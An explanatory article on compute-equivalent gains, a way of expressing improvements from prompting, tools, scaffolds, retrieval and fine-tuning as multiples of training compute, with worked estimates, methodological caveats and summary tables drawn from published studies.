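# Measuring cheap AI improvements in units of training compute

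## What a compute-equivalent gain is

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures an improvement to an AI model by how many times more training compute, the arithmetic done to train the model, would have improved it as much. If a better prompt raises a model's score on a maths test, and the model would have needed five times as much training compute to reach that score with the old prompt, the better prompt has a CEG of 5 on that test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare improvements as different as attaching a calculator to a chatbot and training on a cleaner set of documents.

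### Training compute, loss and benchmarks

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. For a language model, the usual approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but common estimates, which Davidson and colleagues also use, are near 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

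Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes it as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results.

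The standard gauge of pretraining is loss, the error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so lower is better. (Some authors report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss.)

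Loss falls with compute in a very regular way, and a curve that describes the fall is a scaling law. The best-known one, the "Chinchilla" law of 2022, gives the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A developer with a fixed compute budget can use it for a larger model or for more text, and training is compute-optimal when the split between the two gives the lowest loss. With compute-optimal training, the formula gives a loss of about 2.14 at 10^22 FLOP and 2.00 at 10^23. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly 30% of the loss above 1.69. Researchers can therefore predict fairly well how far extra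 compute would lower the loss, which makes compute usable as a yardstick.

Loss, however, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A finished model's loss also does not change when somebody writes it a better prompt. To measure these improvements, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule.

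Benchmark scores are hard to compare. Even on one scale, equal gains can mean very different things. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) contrasts a rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% with a rise from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are five points, but the first removes a little under half of the errors and the second removes all but one in five hundred. In StarPilot, a shooting game used as a test in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20. Units also differ across benchmarks, and there is no obvious way to compare a gain of ten points on a maths exam with a ten per cent reduction in perplexity.

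### The definition

The CEG measures how much more training would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark, which makes gains on different benchmarks comparable. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps.

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model that has had the same compute C and also has the improvement.
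3. Estimate the compute C' that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C'/C.

All the training should be compute-optimal. If the larger model in step 3 is trained wastefully, C' comes out too high and the improvement looks better than it is.

Suppose a benchmark score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP scores 40, and a new prompting trick raises its score to 45. Because 5 points is half of 10, reaching 45 without the trick would take 10^0.5 times as much training compute. C' is therefore 10^22.5 FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10^22, and the CEG is 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

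By the same arithmetic, the CEG depends heavily on the benchmark. If a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score by 20 points, the five-point trick has a CEG of only 1.8. If it raises the score by one point, the CEG is 100,000. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high CEG may simply mean that extra training does little for that test. The 100,000 figure therefore doesn't show that the trick is exceptionally good. In the extreme case, no amount of training would be enough. A bare language model cannot browse the web, so giving it a browser has no meaningful CEG on a task that requires one.

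An improvement can also be narrower than extra pretraining, which tends to help with almost everything. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic. A CEG of 5 on one benchmark therefore does not mean that the improvement is as useful overall as a training run five times larger. A CEG depends on the test, the model family and the scale, and it loses much of its meaning when quoted without them.

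### Effective compute and compute saved

The performance of a family of models follows a rising line when plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale. A better method shifts the line to the left, because every level of performance takes less compute. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this graph to explain effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of the methods and data in use. A training run of 10^23 FLOP with methods 3.2 times as efficient as the old ones has an effective compute of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount the old methods would need to reach the same performance.

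Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of this kind. The compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they had measured a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years. They multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They interpreted this figure by imagining 2012 methods scaled up to 2018 capabilities with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They understandably called the estimate speculative, since the efficiency gain comes from image classification, while the compute growth is for the largest training runs of any kind, including those for systems that play Go.

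The concept is now used well beyond that paper. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adopts it and notes that major AI labs use it in their planning. Redwood Research's forecast in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* also uses it, giving a median guess of a million-fold increase in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. *GATE* also lists limitations of using a single number, including that methods may help more at some scales than at others, and that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at reaching new ones.

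If the gain varies with scale, "compute-equivalent gain" becomes ambiguous. The four steps above measure compute added, which is the extra training a model without the improvement would need to catch up. One could instead measure compute saved, which is how much the improvement reduces the training needed for the same performance. Davidson and colleagues regard the two definitions as equally valid. On the graph, both are horizontal distances between the old line and the new one, but compute added is measured at the improved score p* and compute saved at the original score p.

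The two definitions agree only when the lines are parallel. Suppose models with the prompting trick gain 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, against 10 for models without it. At 10^22 FLOP the scores are still 45 and 40, so compute added is still 3.2. But the score of a model with the trick drops from 45 to 40 when compute is reduced by only a quarter of a tenfold step, so compute saved is 10^0.25, about 1.8.

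Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as compute saved. They distinguish the CEG function, which gives the gain at every level of compute, from the CEG multiplier, which is the function's value at one chosen level. Nearly all published figures are multipliers.

### Where the measure came from

Computer scientists have long compared algorithms by how much computation they need to reach the same result. One sorting method is better than another if it sorts the same list with fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied this comparison to neural networks by examining how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had changed.

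Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as their fixed point. It had scored 79.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses. They trained a series of later networks from scratch, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that score. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. A version of ShuffleNet needed 25 times less by 2018, and EfficientNet needed 44 times less in 2019. EfficientNet used 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the arithmetic per pass. Over the seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have cut the cost of computing 11-fold over the same period.

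The 44-fold gain is an example of compute saved, and it is less certain than it looks. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but came within a fraction of a point of its final score after 62. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Image classification may also have been a slow field, since the same method showed a 61-fold gain in machine translation in three years. The method can only measure savings after some system has reached a given level of performance, so it leaves out any gain AlexNet itself made over earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown thought this omission was large enough to make their figure an underestimate of algorithmic progress.

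Hilton and colleagues developed a similar idea while looking for scaling laws for game-playing systems. Scores in games such as StarPilot rise unevenly, so they measured skill in compute instead. A system's "intrinsic performance" is the least compute that a model of any size in a given family would need to reach the same score. On this measure, the irregular learning curves became smooth power laws. Davidson and colleagues note that a CEG is the ratio of two such numbers.

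Davidson and colleagues extended the CEG to post-training enhancements, which are techniques applied to a model after pretraining. Some are prompts, such as a request to reason step by step. Others are tools, or scaffolds, which are programs that break a task into parts and pass them between copies of the model. Answer selection means generating many solutions and keeping one, such as the most common. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training, and its results depend a good deal on how well the data is chosen or cleaned. Most of the enhancements they studied had a CEG above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They worked from other people's published results, without running experiments of their own, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Gundlach and colleagues have since applied the unit to pretraining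 itself, including network design and the balance between model size and data.

### Spending or ideas

These numbers matter because of a long-running dispute about what drives AI progress. One view is that the main force is steady spending on ever larger training runs. If so, only a few companies can lead (the compute for GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million), progress slows if spending does, and a government can oversee AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. The other view is that much of the progress comes from cheap ideas. If so, competitors can copy an advance within months, and a rule that applies only above some threshold of training compute will miss improvements that people make after training. Without a common unit, the two sides can't easily compare their evidence, because one cites budgets and the other benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues set out to answer a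 further question, whether the ideas that matter are many and small or few and large.

A record of performance alone cannot show how much of a gain came from efficiency and how much from added compute, as OpenAI's recent figures illustrate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at METR, the evaluation group that published their analysis, who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to efficiency rather than to the amount of compute. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining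 for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of compute at nearly the same time. The curve plots loss against release date, so it is consistent with either explanation. Telling them apart requires knowing the training compute of each model.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than five times the common estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model from three years earlier, so the size of the training run can explain only part of the difference in capability. The other improvements may still have been expensive, because the compute of a single run leaves out the experiments that came before it and the price of the data.

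## How a gain is estimated from published results

Measuring a CEG as defined requires training a series of plain models to find which one matches the improved model's score. Teams with a new prompt or tool rarely do this. They usually report the improved model's score beside the scores of a few plain models. In an appendix to their paper, Davidson and colleagues therefore set out a procedure for estimating a CEG from whatever scores are available in a paper.

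### The procedure

The estimate starts, on each benchmark, with finding a smaller model with the improvement that outscores a larger model without it. If the smaller model took 10^22 FLOP to train and the larger one took 10^23, then ten times the compute was not enough to match the improvement, so the CEG is above 10. This is only a lower bound. If nobody tested an even larger model without the improvement, the true gain could be 12 or 1,000.

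Where no such pair exists, a near-match may do. If the improved model falls just short of the larger plain one, by a margin that is small next to the overall effect of scaling, Davidson and colleagues take the compute ratio as a rough point estimate. Another option is to fit a scaling law to the plain models, provided the paper has at least three sizes of them and a simple curve fits their scores well. Running the curve backwards gives the compute at which a plain model would match the improved one. If a plain model with compute C scores f(C), and the improved model scores P with compute C_E, then:

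CEG = f⁻¹(P) / C_E

If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, gaining s points per tenfold increase, then an improvement worth g points has a CEG of 10^(g/s).

A benchmark often yields several ratios, and Davidson and colleagues keep the highest. This makes sense when the ratios are lower bounds, because if one pair of models puts the CEG above 5 and another puts it above 20, both can be true and the second is more informative. But they also apply the rule to near-matches, where this reasoning fails, and it favours pairs whose ratios are high by chance. They make some exceptions. If a paper has several plain baselines, they use the strongest, which lowers the CEG. They discard pairs in which a second enhancement is also at work, and when a paper reports fine-tuning on datasets of different sizes, they use the largest. They also skip benchmarks that measure fairness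 or safety, and report only the tasks they consider most representative. Two people could follow this procedure carefully and get different estimates.

### Comparing pairs: Toolformer

Toolformer is a version of GPT-J (an open model with about 6 billion parameters) that can use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools while it writes. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) compared the model with two larger ones that had no tools, OPT (66 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion).

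Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-J took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23, about 20 times as much. Toolformer, which is built on GPT-J, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, so its CEG on these tests is above 20. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, Toolformer got 40.4% right and GPT-3 got 14.0%. On question answering, Toolformer lost to GPT-3 but beat OPT, which took about 7 times as much compute as GPT-J, so the CEG is above 7. Translation showed no clear improvement, so the CEG is about 1.

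However, the three models come from different families, with different designs and training text, which Davidson and colleagues list as a source of error. This error can be as large as the estimate. On Natural Questions, one of the three question-answering sets, GPT-J without tools scores 12.8 and OPT scores 11.4, so the same procedure gives GPT-J a CEG of 7 even without tools. On the other two sets, GPT-J without tools is within two points of OPT. The tools did help, since Toolformer beats plain GPT-J on all three sets, but the figure of 7 is very weak evidence of how much.

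Undertrained baselines cause a second error. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far less than is compute-optimal. According to the Chinchilla formula, a smaller model trained on more data would have reached the same loss with about 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute OpenAI used. By the same formula, GPT-J used almost no more compute than it needed to reach its loss. Correcting for this lowers the ratio of GPT-3's training compute to GPT-J's from about 20 to about 7, though the correction is rough because the formula predicts loss rather than benchmark scores.

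Davidson and colleagues give the example of PaLM, a family of Google models that were all trained on the same 780 billion tokens. That was too little for the largest model, which can make the estimated gain too high. When they re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with a newer series of models, it fell from a factor of 9 or more on several benchmarks to between 1.2 and 2 on most, although the newer tests were also less mathematical. The estimate can also be too low if the smaller model in a pair was trained on more text than is optimal, because it then used more compute than it needed.

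No plain model can do some tasks. Schick and colleagues built a test called DATESET with questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. Toolformer, which can use a calendar, scores 27.3, while GPT-J scores 3.9, OPT 1.3 and GPT-3 0.8. Nobody can work out today's date from old text, so if the comparison had included a plain model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, it would presumably have failed too, and the lower bound would have been above 20,000. The bound depends entirely on which model was available for comparison. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for many scaffolds, including agents that play Minecraft or run chemistry experiments.

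### Fitting a line: process supervision and Minerva

Process supervision is a way of training a verifier, a model that scores candidate solutions so that a system can submit the best one. People check every step of the reasoning, and the verifier learns from their judgements. The older method, outcome supervision, trains the verifier on whether the final answer is right, so it also rewards solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Lightman and colleagues tested both on a maths benchmark, and process supervision did about 8 points better.

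To convert the 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues needed to know how much extra pretraining would have raised the score. Lightman and colleagues had also tested outcome supervision on a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute, and the score rose 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain requires multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), which is about 8. This figure measures the gain over an already good verifier, so it doesn't include the gain from using a verifier at all.

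This estimate is weak because a line through two points always fits perfectly, even if the true relationship isn't linear. Davidson and colleagues' own rule is to use at least three model sizes, and this case has two. Small errors also change the estimate a lot. If the larger model's true advantage were 16 points, the CEG would be 14, and if it were 24 points, the CEG would be about 6.

Errors grow much faster when the improvement is larger than the gap that sets the slope. For example, a scaffold called LATS raised scores by 39 points on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents. The only guide to the effect of pretraining was a 15-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Davidson and colleagues estimate to differ tenfold in training compute. They calculate that the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400,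 but call this estimate very uncertain. With a gap of 20 points it would be about 90, and with a gap of 10 points about 8,000. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, apply the same slope to a 49-point gain from combining LATS with another scaffold and get 1,848.

A line fitted to two points can even slope the wrong way. In the re-estimate of chain-of-thought prompting, the line for each dataset runs from a 52-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter one. On Aqua, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse, so the line slopes downwards. Using that line to convert the prompt's effect into compute gives a CEG of 0.05, as if the prompt had cut training compute by 95%, even though it raised the score. Davidson and colleagues report the number but call it meaningless.

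More data points improve the estimate only if they belong on the same curve. Lifland and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of eleven models from several developers on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. PaLM scores 26 with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while GPT-3.5 scores 48 with slightly less, an estimated 2 × 10^24. For GPT-4, they averaged four published scores that range from 67 to 87. That average is 31 points above GPT-3.5's score, for an estimated tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 20-point range in GPT-4's published scores corresponds to more than a fourfold difference in compute.

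Minerva at least has a proper family behind it. It is PaLM with further training on scientific papers, from which Google's researchers had taken care not to strip the mathematical notation. It comes in the same three sizes as PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest Minerva beats the largest PaLM, so the CEG is above 67. That much requires no curve. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the three plain PaLM models and ran it backwards, with these results:

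| Benchmark | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5 | 12 |

Majority voting selects the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues find some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the line does not capture how scores really scale. The three PaLM models span a 67-fold range of compute, but 1.2 million times the compute of even the smallest is about 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 2,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Nobody has data on how PaLM would perform at that scale. Their summary table instead gives "above 67" for fine-tuning alone and "above 2,000" with voting. The estimates of 5 and 6 on GSM8k are much more reliable because they lie within the range that the PaLM models cover.

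The method is still in use. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses the general relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### Benchmarks on which scaling barely helps

The largest estimates also arise because some benchmark scores rise slowly with compute, which better data would not change. The five-point prompting trick had a CEG of 3.2 on a benchmark that rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If the benchmark rose only 2 points, the same five-point gain would have a CEG of 10^(5/2), or about 316.

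A shallow slope also makes the estimate very imprecise. If the slope is 10 points per tenfold, give or take 1, the CEG lies between 2.8 and 3.6. If it is 2 points, give or take 1, the CEG lies between 46 and 100,000. A 1-point error in the slope is hard to avoid, because on a test of 500 questions, chance alone moves a score near 40% by about 2 points.

Toolformer's result on ASDiv shows the effect in real data. GPT-3 used 20 times the compute of GPT-J and scored only 6.5 points higher, while OPT, in between, scored lower than GPT-J. Extending a line from GPT-J to GPT-3 would give Toolformer a CEG of more than four million. The lower bound of 20 is more sensible, but it hardly distinguishes big improvements from small ones. With its tools switched off, Toolformer scored 14.8, still just ahead of GPT-3. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on examples of calculator use had improved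 its own arithmetic. Toolformer's 7-point improvement over GPT-J without tools and its 33-point improvement with them therefore both have a CEG "above 20".

Lifland and colleagues, who set out to extend the CEG estimates into a forecast, concluded that the measure has "serious flaws". They point out that the CEG could be infinite on a benchmark where larger models do worse. They allow that a very high CEG may sometimes be real, since tools and scaffolds may supply abilities that language models lack at any realistic size. But they tentatively recommend that future work track raw performance instead, especially over long periods. This avoids the flat-baseline problem but brings back the one the CEG solves, which is that points on different benchmarks are not comparable. It seems better to report the CEG together with the gain in points and the slope of the baseline, so that readers can see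 whether a large CEG comes from a good technique or a flat baseline.

### What a clean measurement needs

Most of these failures come from relying on experiments that other people ran for other purposes. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment designed to measure the gain. The plain and improved models should belong to the same family and differ only in compute and the enhancement. All training should be compute-optimal, and the experimenters should fix the benchmarks beforehand. Testing a wide range of model sizes would then give one curve with the enhancement and one without it, which together would determine the full CEG function that Gundlach and colleagues define.

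Existing leaderboards cannot easily replace this. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-shaped curves to thousands of benchmark results. The curves show the high scores that models with a given pretraining budget reach after current post-training, so they contain no plain baseline.

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) came closest to the ideal experiment in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They studied retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. They trained five models of the same design, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. The search system drew on the same datasets used for training. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, because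 researchers commonly use it to judge pretraining.

Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the five scores without retrieval, rising from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to a ceiling of 94%. They then used the curve to estimate how much training compute a model would need to match each score with retrieval. The smallest model, for example, scored 48.7% alone and 60.6% with retrieval. The curve reaches 60.6% at 2.98 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 5.3 times the model's actual training compute. The table gives their results and two further calculations from the same scores. One is the lower bound found by comparing pairs of models. The other uses the curve to estimate the compute for both scores, whereas Fang and colleagues used it only for the score with retrieval.

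| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain score | With retrieval | Lower bound from pairs | Published CEG | CEG with both scores on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 3.4 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 3.7 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 7.04 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | none | 2.9 | 4.0 |

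All the methods give a gain of a few times from retrieval, and the average is about 5 whichever way one uses the curve. These estimates agree much more closely than those in the Minerva or HotpotQA cases. How the gain changes with model size is less certain. Fang and colleagues note that it first rises and then falls, and suggest that retrieval benefits from a better model. But the second model's plain score is 2.3 points above the curve, which inflates its CEG, and the smallest model's is 2.1 points below. If both scores were on the curve, the gain would fall from the start and then level off.

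The ratio in this experiment leaves out the compute used to train two small models in the search system, which came from another developer. The average CEG also varies by subject, from 2.5 on humanities questions to 6.2 on science and technology and 9.3 on a mixed group of other subjects, so a different exam would have given a different overall figure. Contamination does not seem to explain the gain. About 14% of MMLU's questions appear somewhere in the training data, but removing documents that overlapped with the test made little difference.

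The same paper also reports a larger CEG of 11 for retrieval combined with majority voting and some other techniques, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Fang and colleagues applied the curve from their own models to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model trained on different data and far more text per parameter. They expect this mismatch to make 11 an underestimate, but the estimate again mixes model families.

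Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, also trained a matched series with and without retrieval, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, but converted the gain into extra pretraining text instead of compute. They found that once a model has trained on more than about 5 tokens per parameter, each token in the searchable collection replaces more than one token of pretraining, and that this number keeps rising as training goes on. But they warn that the total benefit may be small if the model is already near its limit. The flat-baseline problem therefore also occurs in a controlled experiment, because any alternative looks efficient when a model learns little from more text.

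They also found that the choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. Retrieval raised the probability given to the correct answer more in smaller models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests more in larger ones. The choice of metric also matters for reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the compute for both stages of training in a single family of chess-playing models. They wanted to find the best way to divide a compute budget and did not calculate a CEG, though their design would suit one. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in a single attempt but, except in the smallest model, barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. A CEG would be well above 1 on the first measure and close to 1 on the second.

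For agents, where plain models cannot do the task, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds, using five models, on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. It reports accuracy and running costs, which differ a great deal. On tasks of middle difficulty, the simplest scaffold averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, and one that plans before acting averaged 6.4. To turn such results into a CEG, researchers would still need to run each scaffold on a series of models that differ only in training compute.

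The requirement of compute-optimal training is harder to meet when a system uses repeated sampling, which means making many attempts at each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the Chinchilla law with a model of repeated sampling. When the compute budget has to cover the attempts as well as training, the best model is much smaller and trained on much more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. A fair test of repeated sampling may therefore need two models at the same budget, one suited to answering once and the other to answering many times.

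## Gains from prompting, tools, scaffolds and answer selection

Few experiments are as well matched as the retrieval study by Fang and colleagues. Most published CEGs for prompts, tools, scaffolds and answer selection come from the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. The models it covers are now obsolete, but people still use nearly all of the techniques.

### The techniques in the 2023 survey

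Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in front of the question. The model works out the task from the examples, without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues described the effect in 2020 with GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in several sizes on the same 300 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to model size. On PhysicalQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with several examples beat the 13-billion model with one. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, it beat the 13-billion model with none. Both results give a CEG of about 2. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion model with examples beat the 175-billion model without any, so the CEG is above 26. A single example was enough for this, so part of the gain may come from showing the model what form of answer the test expects.

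Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Wei and colleagues (2022) did this by prompting with examples that contained worked reasoning. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, so it does poorly on problems that take several steps in a row. If it writes down each intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step.

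WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that can use a text-based web browser. Nakano and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned it on 6,209 demonstrations of people using the browser to research questions from ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations. Davidson and colleagues derive a CEG of about 13 because using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. This is the gain from adding demonstrations, and the gain from having a browser at all could be larger or smaller.

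Nakano and colleagues also combined the browser with best-of-n, where the model generates several answers and submits the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. They trained the scoring model on about 21,500 human comparisons between answers. On TruthfulQA, adding the browser and best-of-n to a 760-million-parameter model improved results more than replacing it with the 175-billion-parameter model, which took 220 times the compute. But TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, which larger models also pick up from their training text, so the figure of 220 is probably high largely because increasing model size alone improves scores little on this test.

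Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) added retrieval to models that had already finished pretraining. Their system, RETRO, has a large database of short passages. As the model writes, the system looks up the passages most similar to the current text, and the model uses them to help predict what comes next. The gains varied by dataset. On Curation Corpus and LAMBADA, retrieval made almost no difference, so the CEG is about 1. On C4, a collection of web pages, a model with 172 million parameters beat a plain one with 1.5 billion, and one with 425 million beat one with 7.5 billion, for CEGs of about 8 and 17. On Wikitext103, the smallest model with retrieval beat the largest without it, which was about 43 times its size. Wikitext103 consists of Wikipedia articles, and a large database is likely to contain much of the same material in some form, which may explain part of that result.

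Cobbe and colleagues (2021) had a model attempt 7,500 school maths problems, 100 times each, and then fine-tuned a copy of it as a verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct. Given a new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on the same problems but answered only once, which gives verification a CEG above 26.

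AlphaCode, a DeepMind system from 2022, writes thousands of candidate programs for each problem in a coding competition. It discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement and submits ten of the rest. Li and colleagues added six refinements to this procedure. A 300-million-parameter model with all six solved 7.5% of problems, and a 1-billion-parameter model with none of them solved 6.7%. Training the larger model took about six times as much compute, so the CEG is about 6.

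Only one of the six refinements is a way of choosing which solutions to submit, although the survey's summary table describes all six that way. It groups the candidates by how they behave on extra tests and submits one from each of the ten largest groups. The other five change the fine-tuning. In the 1-billion-parameter model, those five raised the solve rate from 6.7% to 12.4%, and adding the grouping left it at 12.2%. At 1,000 candidates per problem, the gain of 6 therefore seems to come almost entirely from better fine-tuning. Another comparison is more informative about answer selection. The 300-million-parameter model with a million candidates beat a 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand, though the larger model had taken about 100 times the training compute.

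LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a scaffold that treats a task as a tree of possible actions. The model proposes several next steps, tries them out (for example, by running the code it has written), estimates how promising each one is and reflects on the failures. The program then searches the better branches more. On the HumanEval programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt. GPT-4 used an estimated ten times as much training compute, so the CEG is above 10, but LATS needs roughly 80 calls to the model per problem.

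| Technique | CEG | Benchmark | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | about 2 | PhysicalQA, CoQA | GPT-3 6.7B with several examples beats 13B with one or none |
| Few-shot prompting | above 26 | SuperGLUE | GPT-3 6.7B with examples beats 175B with none |
| Chain-of-thought | about 9 | GSM8k, MAWPS, Sports | helps PaLM 62B more than growth to 540B |
| Chain-of-thought | above 67 | Letter Concat | helps PaLM 8B more than growth to 540B |
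| Chain-of-thought, second estimate | 1.2 to 2 | seven of eight datasets | line through models of 52B and 175B |
| WebGPT | about 13 | ELI5 | eight times the demonstrations helps more than growth from 13B to 175B |
| WebGPT with best-of-n | above 220 | TruthfulQA | helps a 760M model more than growth to 175B |
| Retrieval | about 1 | Curation Corpus, LAMBADA | almost no improvement |
| Retrieval | 8 and 17 | C4 | 172M beats 1.5B; 425M beats 7.5B |
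| Retrieval | 43 | Wikitext103 | 172M beats 7.5B |
| Verification | above 26 | GSM8k | 6B with 100 candidates beats 175B with one |
| AlphaCode refinements | about 6 | coding competitions | 300M with all six beats 1B with none |
| AlphaCode, 1,000 times the samples | above 100 | coding competitions | 300M beats 9B |
| LATS | above 10 | HumanEval | GPT-3.5 with LATS beats GPT-4 |
| LATS | about 400 | HotpotQA | extrapolation from two points |

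(B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters.)

### Chain-of-thought as a test case

Chain-of-thought is the only technique in the table for which Davidson and colleagues made estimates from two model families, and the two estimates differ widely.

The first estimate uses Wei and colleagues' results with PaLM. On GSM8k and MAWPS, two sets of maths word problems, writing out the reasoning helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters would have. The same was true on Sports, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The CEG is about 9 on each of these three benchmarks. It is above 67 on Letter Concat, which asks the model to join the last letters of several words.

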